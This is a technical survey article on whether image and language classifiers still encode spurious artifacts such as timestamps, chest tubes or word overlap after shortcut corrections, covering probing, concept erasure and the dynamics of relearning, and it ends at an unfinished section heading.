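# Residual artifact encoding after a shortcut correction, and the risk that the shortcut returns

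## The difference between encoding an artifact and using it

An image classifier learns whatever in its training images predicts the label, even if it is irrelevant to the task. Suppose the camera printed a timestamp on some of the melanoma photographs in a skin-lesion classifier's training set and on no other photographs. The timestamp is an artifact, meaning a feature of the input that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid bearing on the diagnosis. A classifier that learns to predict melanoma from the timestamp has learned a shortcut. It will score well on test images from the same source but misclassify a harmless mole whose photograph has a timestamp. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes the spurious correlation, which is in the data, from the shortcut, which exists only once a model bases its decisions on that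 correlation. Papers on the subject also call this reliance "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following its questioner's body language.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, and trained several standard image networks on the result. One of them, a ResNet-18, classified 84% of clean test images correctly. When the researchers put a timestamp on every test image, accuracy fell to 54%, although the lesions were the same. These timestamps were added for the experiment, but some of the original ISIC2019 images also contain rulers, band-aids and skin markings. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin-condition diagnosis, cites work by Bissoto and colleagues in which classifiers trained on such collections stayed accurate even after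 the researchers had removed the lesion from the image.

A correction is any change to data, weights or activations that aims to stop a model from relying on a shortcut. After many corrections, an image classifier's predictions no longer depend on whether an image has a timestamp, but its internal activations still show whether one is present. The classifier still encodes the artifact but no longer uses it, and whether it counts as repaired depends on how much importance one gives to that difference.

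### Encoder, head and probe

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, write a classifier as two functions in sequence, f(x) = F(R(x)). The encoder R turns the input x into a list of numbers, called the representation, and the head F turns the representation into a prediction. The split usually comes just before the last layer, so the head is a single linear layer. Some corrections split the network earlier, and the head is then everything after the split.

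A model uses an artifact to the degree that its output changes when only the artifact changes. A researcher can measure use without examining the network's internals, by pasting a timestamp onto a clean image and comparing the outputs for the two versions. A model encodes an artifact when its representation of an image contains information about the artifact. To test for encoding, a researcher freezes the encoder, collects the representations of images with and without timestamps, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. Decodability is how well the probe distinguishes the two groups. Residual encoding is the information about the artifact that remains in the representation after a correction.

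A representation might consist of only two numbers, (s, t), where s is higher when the lesion looks more malignant, and t is 1 if the image has a timestamp and 0 if it doesn't. A head that computes s + 3t uses the timestamp heavily, while a head that computes s doesn't use it at all. The encoder is the same in both cases, so a probe that reads only t identifies every timestamp whichever head is used.

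Real representations are longer, and an artifact is rarely confined to one number, but the same algebra applies. Suppose a timestamp shifts the representation by a vector d. The score from a linear head with weights w then changes by the dot product w·d, which is zero whenever w is perpendicular to d, however large the shift. A ResNet-18 ends in a representation of 512 numbers, and the output of a two-class linear head depends on a single direction in that space. The remaining 511 dimensions can hold information that doesn't affect the output but that a probe can still detect.

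Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed that a model can encode information without using it, and can use information that probes decode poorly. They studied a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and carries a vector, or token, for each patch through its layers. They fine-tuned it to count objects, trained probes to predict the count at each layer, and separately swapped tokens between runs on images with different counts. In the final layers, a probe recovered the count from the object tokens with more than 90% accuracy, yet swapping those tokens no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the object tokens, but swapping them could still change the prediction. The experiment covers only one model and synthetic images, and the count is the model's target rather than an artifact. It also doesn't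 measure how often encoding and use differ.

By late 2026 the distinction between encoding information and using it is standard in the literature on interpreting neural networks. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits amnesic probing with making it explicit. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information that a probe had identified and found that the probe's performance does not necessarily indicate how much the removal affects behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises the possibility that some decodable information may only be left over from earlier processing. To test whether a network uses the information, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) proposes changing it and checking whether the later computation changes too.

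When a linear probe fails to detect the timestamp, the encoder may still represent it in a form that no linear rule can recover, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. A claim that a correction has removed an artifact from an encoder therefore holds only relative to the probes used to look for it.

### Measuring use and encoding

Average accuracy hides shortcuts, because most test images usually follow the same correlation as the training images. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided the data into groups, one for each combination of label and artifact, and reported worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group where the model did worst. The skin-lesion data has four groups: melanoma and non-melanoma, each with and without a timestamp. A model that relies on the timestamp will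 fail on non-melanoma lesions with a timestamp and, if timestamps were common enough in training, on melanomas without one.

Their Waterbirds benchmark, which later work on corrections often uses, has the same structure. It combines photographs of water birds and land birds with water or land backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. In 2019, a standard network averaged 97.3% accuracy but reached only 60.0% on its worst group.

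Worst-group accuracy measures only indirectly whether a model uses an artifact. It requires someone to know about the artifact and label it, and a group can also score badly because its images are hard. Small groups make the figure noisy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found minority samples so scarce in realistic validation data that choosing between corrected models became unreliable. In the timestamp experiment, the decisive training group, non-melanoma with a timestamp, is empty, and Pahde and colleagues could test the model on that group only because they could add timestamps to images themselves.

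Probe accuracy is the obvious but imprecise measure of encoding. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) probed a language model for parts of speech and, as a control, for tags assigned to words at random. On one layer, the probes reached 97.5% accuracy for the real tags and 91.9% for the random ones. A large probe can memorise arbitrary tags, so the two accuracies are close even though only the parts of speech reflect a regularity in the representation.

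Voita and Titov proposed to measure instead how many bits it would take to send the labels to somebody who already has the representations. In the online version of this method, the sender transmits a first small block of labels at full price, log₂ K bits each for K classes. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, where each label costs −log₂ p bits, p being the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. They retrain on everything sent so far, move to the next block, and continue until the data run out. The total is the online codelength, an estimate of the minimum description length. Mendelson and Belinkov turn it into a ratio, which they call compression:

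compression = (n log₂ K) / (online codelength)

Here n is the number of labels, so the numerator is the code length needed to send them without a probe. A value near 1 means that the representation hardly helped. On the layer just mentioned, compression was about 53 for parts of speech and 10 for the random tags, a fivefold difference, while accuracy differed by only a few points.

If half of 1,000 lesion images have a timestamp, encoding the labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If a probe needs only ten images before it gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the total falls to about 160 bits and compression is 6.2. If it guesses at chance for the first 500 images and then reaches the same probability, the total is about 576 bits and compression is 1.7. Both probes end with the same accuracy, but their compression differs because it measures how easily a learner can extract the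 timestamp. That is closer to what worries people about residual encoding, although a head that learns from diagnoses rather than timestamp labels faces a somewhat different problem.

### Where corrections act and what they leave behind

The simplest correction replaces only the head. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced this method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They discard the original head, use the old encoder to compute representations of held-out images drawn equally from every group, and fit a new linear head by logistic regression. In the balanced set a timestamp does not predict melanoma, so giving it weight in the new head does not improve its fit. The method often matches far more elaborate training on worst-group accuracy. But the encoder is unchanged, so a probe for the artifact is exactly as accurate after the correction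 as before, and that accuracy can be high. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) predicted the background from a standard Waterbirds encoder with about 91% accuracy in the worst group.

Group-reweighted training works on the whole network. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

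minimise over θ: max over groups g of E[loss(θ; x, y) | g]

Every layer can adapt, so the encoder could in principle drop the timestamp, but the objective doesn't require it to. The loss counts wrong diagnoses, and giving the timestamp no weight in the head can reduce the loss as much as removing it from the encoder. Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of group DRO's gains to better weights in the last layer. Their comparison mainly concerned how well the encoder represents the valid features, so it only indirectly supports expecting high residual encoding.

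Adversarial removal targets the encoding itself. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes a version by Kim and colleagues in which a second network, the artifact detector, learns to predict the artifact while the main model trains to share as little information with the detector as possible. Of the corrections discussed here, this one should leave the least artifact encoding in the model. However, its effectiveness depends on how good the detector is, and a detector's failure to find the artifact doesn't prove that the encoding is gone, just as a probe's failure doesn't.

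Anders and colleagues propose Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which treats the artifact as a direction in the network's activations. The method starts by collecting one layer's activations for melanoma images with and without timestamps, then fitting a concept activation vector (CAV) that points from the activations without timestamps to those with them. Delzer and Bender explain that the images should all come from one class because timestamps are correlated with melanoma, so a vector fitted across classes would also capture how melanoma looks.

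The older way to fit a CAV is to train a linear classifier to separate the two sets and use its weights as the vector. Pahde and colleagues showed that these weights can point well away from the true direction, because the classifier also uses unrelated variation in the activations to separate the sets. Their alternative, the pattern CAV, regresses the activations on the artifact label. With a yes-or-no label, this is equivalent to taking the difference between the two group means. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) compared both kinds of vector with the average change in activations when they added an artifact to the input. In a VGG-16 network, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 for the vector based on correlation with the label and below 0.6 for the classifier weights.

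Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) is one of three ClArC variants that use the vector. During fine-tuning, it adds the artifact to the activations of every image, melanoma or not, by setting their value along the vector to the typical timestamp value. The direction then no longer distinguishes the classes, and the later layers learn to give it less weight. The method has no step that removes the timestamp signal from the earlier layers.

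Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) removes the artifact at inference and can do without retraining. For activations a, a CAV v of length 1 and the mean activation z of artifact-free images, it passes on

h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

The first term removes the component of a along v, and the second replaces it with that of an average artifact-free image. Taking the dot product with v gives v·h(a) = v·z for every image, so later layers cannot use this component to distinguish images. Everything perpendicular to v passes unchanged, and residual encoding can survive there. If the timestamp shifts the activations by a vector whose cosine with v is c, the projection leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of that shift's length, which is 44% for c = 0.9 and 80% for c = 0.6. Whether a probe can detect the remainder depends on how much ordinary images vary in the same direction, but one imperfect vector is unlikely to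 erase an artifact completely. The layers before the projection also keep the full signal. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found in *Reactive Model Correction* that the projection may also damage valid features that overlap with v.

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), from Dreyer and colleagues, leaves the activations alone and makes the head less sensitive to them. It fine-tunes the model with an additional penalty:

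penalty = (∇ₐF(a) · v)²

This is the squared rate at which the output changes as the activations move along v. Driving it to zero stops the output from changing along v, at least near the training images, since a gradient is local. Every layer up to the chosen one has to stay frozen, because otherwise the artifact's direction would drift away from v during fine-tuning. The encoding at that layer therefore doesn't change, and the correction affects only how later layers use it.

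Even there, the correction does not always succeed. With a pattern CAV, Pahde and colleagues raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on the all-timestamp test set from 54% to 73%, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76%. On EfficientNet-B0, the same correction raised all-timestamp accuracy only from 55% to 61%. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) has since applied RR-ClArC and P-ClArC to more medical data, including endoscopy images with an inserted timestamp.

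### When a correction is complete

On one view, a correction is complete once the model no longer uses the artifact. A timestamp can harm a patient only by changing a prediction. If adding the timestamp to an image changes no output, it changes nobody's diagnosis, even if a probe can still detect it in the activations. Encoders also hold a lot of information that their task does not need. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites evidence that language models encode linguistic properties that play no role in the task they were trained on. A standard that forbade all such information would rule out nearly every useful encoder.

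The opposing view holds that a correction is incomplete while the artifact can still be read from the encoder's representations, because any test of whether the model uses the artifact covers only one head, one set of weights and one collection of inputs. Mendelson and Belinkov object that good results on specially built test data describe only the model's predictions, not how its internal representations changed. If the encoder still separates images with timestamps from images without, changing a few head weights is enough to restore the shortcut, and the next person to alter the model may do so without noticing.

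The two views differ on re-emergence, which is when a model starts using an artifact again after a correction. A timestamp is easy to see, and a network that never encoded one could learn to from new data. Residual encoding therefore matters to the extent that it makes the shortcut's return more likely or faster than in a comparable model without it. The model could start using the artifact again in three ways.

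Further fine-tuning is the most direct way for the shortcut to return. For example, a hospital might update the corrected classifier on new photographs in which timestamps again accompany melanoma, and training would put weight back on the timestamp direction that the encoder still represents. Fine-tuning can also undo a correction by accident. Delzer and Bender warn that if the layers before a P-ClArC projection are free to change, the network may learn a representation in which the artifact no longer lies along v, so the projection would fail to remove it.

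The shortcut can also return when developers train a new head on the same encoder. They often do this for another task, such as predicting which lesions need a biopsy. A correction made only in the old head's weights does not carry over to the new one. If timestamps correlate with biopsies in the new data, the new head can learn to use the timestamp information still in the encoder's output.

Distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it is later used on, can bring the shortcut back without any further training. Suppose a new camera prints the date in larger type or in another corner, which shifts the representation by d′ instead of the d produced by the old timestamp. A head with w·d = 0 passed every test with the old timestamps, but w·d′ need not be zero.

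## When theory predicts that a later learner will pick the artifact up again

A classifier whose head has only two inputs is enough to work out when further training restores a shortcut, and how fast. Let the diagnosis y be +1 for melanoma and −1 for a harmless lesion, and let a be +1 for a photograph with a timestamp and −1 for one without. In the data for the further training, a equals y with probability q. For each photograph the encoder outputs a lesion score m and an artifact coordinate sa, where s is the strength with which it represents the timestamp. The head computes the log-odds of melanoma, called the logit,

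z = w₁m + w₂·sa

and converts them to a probability. A correction has set w₂ to zero. The head therefore ignores the timestamp, while a probe can still read it from the second coordinate.

### One step of further training

The logistic loss on one photograph is log(1 + e^(−yz)). Its derivative with respect to w₂ is −y·sa·ε, where ε is the probability that the model gives to the wrong diagnosis. One step of gradient descent with step size η therefore moves w₂ from zero to ηs times the average of y·a·ε over the training data. The product ya is +1 with probability q and −1 otherwise, so its mean is 2q − 1. Since the head ignores the timestamp, ε is unrelated to ya, provided that lesions with a misleading timestamp are no harder to diagnose than the rest. The average is then (2q − 1)r, where r is the mean of ε, and the step changes the logit by

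w₂·sa = ηs²(2q − 1)r · a

The step also changes w₁, but that affects a photograph equally with and without its timestamp.

Suppose the corrected model still gives the wrong diagnosis an average probability of 0.2, so r = 0.2. With q = 0.95 and s = 1, the logit changes by 0.18η·a. With s = 0.1, it changes by 0.0018η·a, one hundredth as much. With q = 0.5, it doesn't change for any value of s.

Relearning thus requires new data in which the artifact again predicts the label, and a model that still has some error. Low confidence counts as error. A model that classifies every training photograph correctly with probability 0.8 has r = 0.2, so the timestamp can still reduce its loss. At probability 0.999, r is 0.001 and the first step is 200 times smaller. Balanced data protect less than the formula's zero at q = 0.5 suggests, because the formula assumes that the two groups are equally hard. If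 the mean of ε is 0.1 where the timestamp agrees with the diagnosis and 0.3 where it disagrees, the average of y·a·ε at q = 0.5 is −0.1, and the head starts to use a timestamp as evidence against melanoma.

The usual probe does not reveal the factor s². If the artifact coordinate is exactly s or −s, a probe that checks its sign is right every time, whether s is 1 or 0.1. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.05 on the coordinate, the same probe is still right for practically 100% of photographs at s = 1 and 97.7% at s = 0.1, although relearning starts a hundred times more slowly at s = 0.1.

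Encoding strength s affects how fast a linear head relearns the artifact more than how much the head finally relies on it. If the lesion part of the logit is well calibrated and timestamps are unrelated to a lesion's appearance within each diagnosis, the best possible head adds ln(q/(1 − q))·a to the logit, which is 2.94a at q = 0.95. That requires w₂ = 2.94 for s = 1 and w₂ = 29.4 for s = 0.1. Training for long enough reaches either value, but early stopping and weight decay both favour the smaller one. Weight decay penalises squared weights, so its penalty on w₂ is a hundred times larger when s = 0.1.

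The analysis so far assumes a frozen encoder. If training can also change s, then s grows at a rate proportional to w₂ and w₂ at a rate proportional to s, so each speeds up the other. Suppose η = 0.01, q = 0.95 and r is held at 0.2. With a frozen encoder, the timestamp moves the logit by 0.5 after about 280 steps from s = 1 and 28,000 from s = 0.1. With a trainable encoder, this takes about 240 and 1,500 steps. A faint residual encoding therefore delays the shortcut's return much more when only a new head is trained than when the whole network is fine-tuned. In this model an artifact with s = 0 would never come back, because both gradients vanish, but a real network probably responds at least slightly to any visible change in its input.

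In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied the same two quantities in networks trained from scratch, calling them predictivity (how reliably a feature indicates the label) and availability (how easily a model can extract it). Among other methods, they raised availability by multiplying a feature by a constant, as s does here. When two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. When the constant was 64 times larger for the shortcut, the networks preferred the shortcut even though it indicated the label correctly 85% of the time and the valid feature did so 90% of the time. Linear models showed little of this bias, but it appeared with a single hidden layer and was stronger in deeper networks. In a ResNet-18, making an object larger in the image had a similar effect. None of these networks had undergone a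 correction, so the results bear on relearning only by analogy, but they suggest that in deep networks an artifact's strength also influences which feature the model ends up relying on.

### When nobody retrains the model

Without a training step, a shortcut can return only if the correction left some of it in place. The model's output is f(x, a), where a is the artifact and x is everything else in the photograph. If f(x, a) = f(x, a′) for every x and every pair of artifact values a and a′, then the output is some function g(x) that does not involve the artifact. Distribution shift changes how often each combination of x and a occurs, but it doesn't change f, so the frozen model still computes g(x). Accuracy may fall because the new lesions are harder, but the model cannot revert to the shortcut.

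If a frozen model starts using timestamps at a new hospital, its output always depended on them for some inputs. Either the dependence was too small to notice, it occurred only under conditions missing from the tests, or nobody measured it.

Unless the correction reduces the weight on the artifact to exactly zero, a small remaining dependence can become a large one when the encoder represents the artifact more strongly. If the artifact coordinate is 0 without a timestamp and 1 with one, and the correction left a weight of 0.1 on it, a timestamp adds 0.1 to the logit. This changes the diagnosis only for lesions whose predicted probability of melanoma was between 47.5% and 50% without the timestamp, and a test set of a few hundred photographs may contain hardly any. If a new camera prints a timestamp that the encoder represents ten times as strongly, the timestamp adds 1.0, and the model diagnoses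 melanoma for every lesion that was between 27% and 50%.

Conditional use is harder to find because its effect can be exactly zero on every test example. Suppose a nonlinear head contains the term max(0, t − 2), where t is the artifact coordinate. This term adds 8 to the logit at t = 10, but both the term and its gradient are zero at t = 0 and t = 1, so even RR-ClArC's gradient penalty would have no effect on it at those values.

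### Guarantees against linear heads

Corrections that act on the encoding are meant to protect against new heads too, and for linear heads there is an exact condition for when they do. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, say that a representation linearly guards a property if no linear predictor of that property achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. They proved that this is true exactly when the mean representation is the same for every value of the property. For the timestamp, the condition is

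E[h | a = +1] = E[h | a = −1]

where h is the representation. One direction of the proof is short. The average output of a linear predictor over a group is its output at the group's mean. With a convex loss, spreading the outputs around that average cannot lower the expected loss. No linear predictor can therefore do better than it would if every photograph had its group's mean representation, and if the means coincide, those representations are all identical.

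An eraser that maps h to Ph + b achieves linear guardedness if and only if PΣ = 0, where Σ is the covariance between the representation and the property. For a yes-or-no property, Σ points along the difference between the two group means, so P must map that direction to zero. P-ClArC does this at its layer if the pattern CAV is computed from photographs of all diagnoses together. Belrose and colleagues' eraser, LEACE, satisfies this condition with the smallest possible mean squared change to the representation. It rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, projects out the direction that covaries with the property, and then reverses the rescaling.

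Linear guardedness is about predicting the timestamp, whereas a new head predicts diagnoses. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) asked whether the output of such a head could still reveal the erased property. They defined guardedness against log-linear probes, meaning logistic or softmax classifiers. For a head that chooses between two classes, they proved that its predictions reveal no more about a two-valued property than a probe could extract directly. The head's prediction is a threshold on a linear score. If it revealed the timestamp, the same threshold with its outputs relabelled would be a successful probe, which contradicts the assumption that none exists. The proof covers a simplified family of probes that output only two probability values. Equal means alone would not guarantee this result, because a linear score can have the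 same mean in both groups and still exceed the threshold more often in one.

With more than two classes, the protection can fail completely. For example, the representations might form four equal clusters around (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), with timestamps only on the photographs in the first and third. The photographs with and without timestamps then both have their mean at (0, 0), so a linear probe finds nothing. But a four-class softmax head with one large weight vector pointing at each cluster can identify the cluster, which determines whether there is a timestamp. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on representations of short biographies in the language model BERT, after linearly erasing the subject's gender. They found heads with four to eight classes whose predicted labels revealed gender almost perfectly. This is a worst case, because they had trained those heads to reveal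 gender. Ordinary heads that distinguished two professions revealed little about it.

These guarantees hold for the distribution on which the eraser was fitted. The group means are estimated from a sample, and they differ slightly on new data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of face photographs. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A linear probe for the erased attribute scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as the theory requires, and 0.54 to 0.55 on new faces. This sampling error shrinks as the fitting sample grows. A changed artifact is a separate problem, because if a new camera's timestamp shifts the representation by d′, there is no guarantee that Pd′ = 0.

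The guarantees also do not cover nonlinear heads. On the same new faces, a small neural network recovered the erased attribute with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90. This matters for corrections in the middle of a classifier, where all the later layers together act as a nonlinear head. Some methods apply a fixed nonlinear transformation and then erase linearly. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that these methods protect only against linear classifiers in the transformed space. Their own method minimises a broader, kernel-based measure of statistical dependence, and they find that stronger protection leaves less task information. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a property from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data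 arose.

The guarantee also no longer holds once the encoder trains further, because the artifact's direction can move away from the one that P removes, as with a P-ClArC projection. Refitting the eraser after each update would restore equal means, but the encoder could still learn to represent the artifact nonlinearly. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent would lead to this.

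### Erasing an artifact that predicts the diagnosis

Artifacts that need correcting predict the label, so erasing them also removes some information about the label. In the two-coordinate encoder with s = 1, suppose the lesion score m is y plus normal noise of standard deviation 1, half the lesions are melanomas, and q = 0.95. The average lesion score is then 0.9 among photographs with a timestamp and −0.9 among those without, because most photographs with a timestamp show melanomas. The difference between the group means is (1.8, 2). A linear eraser has to remove that whole direction, which leaves only the quantity m − 0.9a.

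Before the erasure, a head with w₂ = 0 classified 84% of lesions correctly and did not use the timestamp. After the erasure, the remaining score averages 0.1 for melanomas with a timestamp and 1.9 for melanomas without one. The best head is now right for 54% of the photographs where the timestamp agrees with the diagnosis and 97% of those where it disagrees, or 56% overall at q = 0.95. Adding a timestamp now lowers the score by 1.8, so in this example the attempt to remove the encoding has created a reversed shortcut.

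He and colleagues proved that the conflict is general for linear scores. If the artifact and the label are associated and the representation linearly guards the artifact, any linear score that differs on average between the diagnoses must also differ on average with the artifact within at least one diagnosis. Their medical example follows the same pattern as the timestamps. In 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, 88% of the images with a chest tube also showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Doctors insert the tube to treat the condition, so a classifier can use it as a shortcut. After LEACE, the AUROC of a linear pneumothorax classifier fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and the classifier ranked treated cases lower than untreated ones. The AUROC of a small neural network fell by only 0.021, so much of the diagnostic information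 survived in nonlinear form.

After the erasure, a classifier could also still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870. Another method, which subtracts the part of each image's representation that a regression on the artifact predicts, made the tube easier for a neural network to detect within each diagnosis than it was with no correction.

An alternative is to estimate the artifact's direction separately within each diagnosis, as when fitting a CAV on images from one class. In the worked example, melanomas with and without a timestamp differ only in the second coordinate, so the eraser removes (0, 1) and leaves the lesion score intact. On the radiographs, a version of LEACE built this way brought the linear classifier back to 0.865, and leakage within diagnoses was about the same as with ordinary LEACE. But this approach needs enough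 images of every combination of label and artifact. Only 170 radiographs showed a tube without a pneumothorax, and the corresponding training group in the ISIC2019 timestamp experiment was empty.

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) constructed an eraser that removes a concept while exactly preserving the representation's covariance with the label. This can help a head that isn't retrained. However, they also proved that if someone retrains a linear head without regularisation, all erasers that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions. The loss of linear label information then depends only on which directions the eraser removes, not on how it treats the rest of the representation.

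Refitting the head can also undo part of the benefit. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies, the typical difference between women and men in how often a classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised it to 0.158. Linear guardedness allows this because it equalises the two groups' overall means, but differences within a profession can remain.

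Stronger erasers also have a limit. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, considered predictions that are fully independent of a group attribute, which here is the timestamp. The error rate in each group is at least the difference between the share of photographs the model calls melanoma and the share that are melanoma. Independence means the model calls the same share melanoma in both groups, but the true share is 0.95 with timestamps and 0.05 without. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so at least one group has an error rate of 45% or more. With balanced diagnoses, the general bound on the sum is 2q − 1 for q above one half, and it falls to zero at q = 0.5. The bound applies to errors on data where the correlation holds.

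*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar limit in terms of information. If an eraser removes all information about a concept A from a representation X, the result can carry at most H(X|A) bits about X, where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X once A is known. If X consists of only the diagnosis y and the artifact a, with q = 0.95, this limit is 0.29 bits, while the diagnosis alone carries one bit.

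A corrected classifier doesn't have to be independent of the timestamp in this sense. A model that looks only at lesions will call more timestamped photographs melanoma whenever more of them show melanomas, and it is right to do so. What a correction should achieve is independence within each diagnosis, and Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that one cannot have both kinds at once. If the groups have different rates of disease, features that are independent of the group overall and also within each diagnosis carry no information about the disease. For approximate independence they derived a bound, which for a yes-or-no decision is

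|TPR − FPR| ≤ (overall gap + within-diagnosis gap) / base-rate gap

Within one group, TPR is the share of melanomas that the model classifies as melanoma, and FPR is the share of harmless lesions that it classifies as melanoma. The overall gap is the difference between the groups in how often the model predicts melanoma. The within-diagnosis gap is the larger of the groups' differences in TPR and FPR. For a classifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the two gaps add up to at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the classifier ignores the timestamp, the within-diagnosis gap is zero and the overall gap is exactly 0.72.

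The same arithmetic makes residual encoding harder to measure. At q = 0.95, anyone who knows the diagnosis can guess the timestamp with 95% accuracy, so a probe may score that well on an encoder that represents only the lesion. Comparing the probe's score with the score expected from the diagnosis alone can also mislead. On the radiographs after LEACE, the best classifier for the tube had an overall AUROC of 0.804, below the 0.886 that He and colleagues calculated for the diagnosis alone, yet the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A probe for residual encoding therefore has to compare images within each diagnosis.

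## Tests on the corrected model as it stands: probing and amplification

Researchers can test a corrected model without further training by probing its representations, or by strengthening the artifact's trace in those representations and checking whether the predictions change. In the best-known probing results, which come from language models, more robust models did not encode less of the artifact, contrary to expectation.

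### Language models that became more robust and easier to probe

In 2021, Mendelson and Belinkov studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In the standard training sets, a premise usually entails a hypothesis whose words all appear in it. This link between word overlap and entailment is an artifact of the data, since "the dog chased the cat" doesn't entail "the cat chased the dog". The HANS test set was built to expose models that use this shortcut. Every hypothesis in it overlaps with its premise, so a model that relies on word overlap fails on the pairs without entailment.

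The corrections they tested all use a second, weaker model that learns the artifact. The main model's training then discounts whatever the weak model can already predict. One of them, debiased focal loss, gives each example the loss

−(1 − p_b)^γ · log p_m

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak and main models assign to the correct label. If the weak model is 90% sure of the correct label and γ = 2, the example counts for only 1% of its normal weight.

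Mendelson and Belinkov fine-tuned the language model BERT on MNLI, a large inference dataset, with and without corrections, and trained linear probes to detect overlap. The uncorrected model had a compression of 3.2 and an accuracy of 38.9% on the HANS pairs without entailment. Debiased focal loss raised compression to 4.8 and accuracy on those pairs to 75.3%. All eight corrected MNLI models had higher compression and HANS accuracy than the uncorrected one. Strengthening the correction by raising γ from 1 to 4 increased compression further. Compression for nine general linguistic properties, such as tense, hardly changed, so the corrections did not make all information easier to extract.

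The relationship is less regular across datasets. Mendelson and Belinkov calculated the correlation between robustness and compression for seven combinations of dataset and artifact. Six were positive, between 0.29 and 0.76, and one was −0.26. Each was calculated from only six to eight models, so none alone would be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. On SNLI, an older inference dataset, two corrected models had lower compression for overlap than the uncorrected model but still did better on HANS.

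A year later, in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) showed that a correction can improve both measures. On MNLI, three existing corrections raised compression for overlap from 3.29 to between 3.68 and 4.34. Their own method pulls together the representations of examples that share a label but differ in the artifact, and pushes apart those that share the artifact but differ in label. It lowered compression to 2.79 and had the best HANS accuracy, 68.3%, compared with 61.2% for the uncorrected model and at most 67.3% for the other corrections. A probe still detected overlap with 85% accuracy, down from 89%.

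### Why training against an artifact might sharpen its encoding

One explanation follows from the arithmetic of another common correction, called product of experts. During training it multiplies the main model's probabilities by the weak model's and fits the product to the labels. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, give the main model that minimises this loss:

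p_m(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) / p_b(y | x)

If the weak model's probabilities are accurate, and the artifact and the valid features are independent within each label, the division cancels the artifact. But Xiong and colleagues found that the weak models in common use are poorly calibrated. Suppose the premise entails the hypothesis in 90% of overlapping pairs, but the weak model assigns entailment a probability of 99%. The true odds are 9 to 1 and the weak model's are 99 to 1, so the best main model has to detect overlap and divide the odds of entailment by 11 when it is present. Xiong and colleagues did not measure encoding, but their formula implies that training with a poorly calibrated weak model favors keeping the artifact in the main model's representation.

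A change in which examples influence training most may have a similar effect. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) explains that these losses shrink the updates from examples that the weak model predicts correctly. Training then depends mostly on the examples the weak model gets wrong. Among those, overlap tends to go with non-entailment, so the artifact again helps predict the label, but in the opposite direction.

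These results suggest that decodability is a poor sign that a model is currently misusing an artifact. On MNLI, ranking models by decodability would have placed the most robust ones among the most suspect. Mendelson and Belinkov say that easier extraction is not necessarily bad, since a model may need to represent negation, another artifact they studied, to understand a sentence. However, HANS accuracy measures only a model's current behavior. A more strongly encoded artifact could help the same model relearn the shortcut faster, and neither group tested that.

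### The Association Restoration Test

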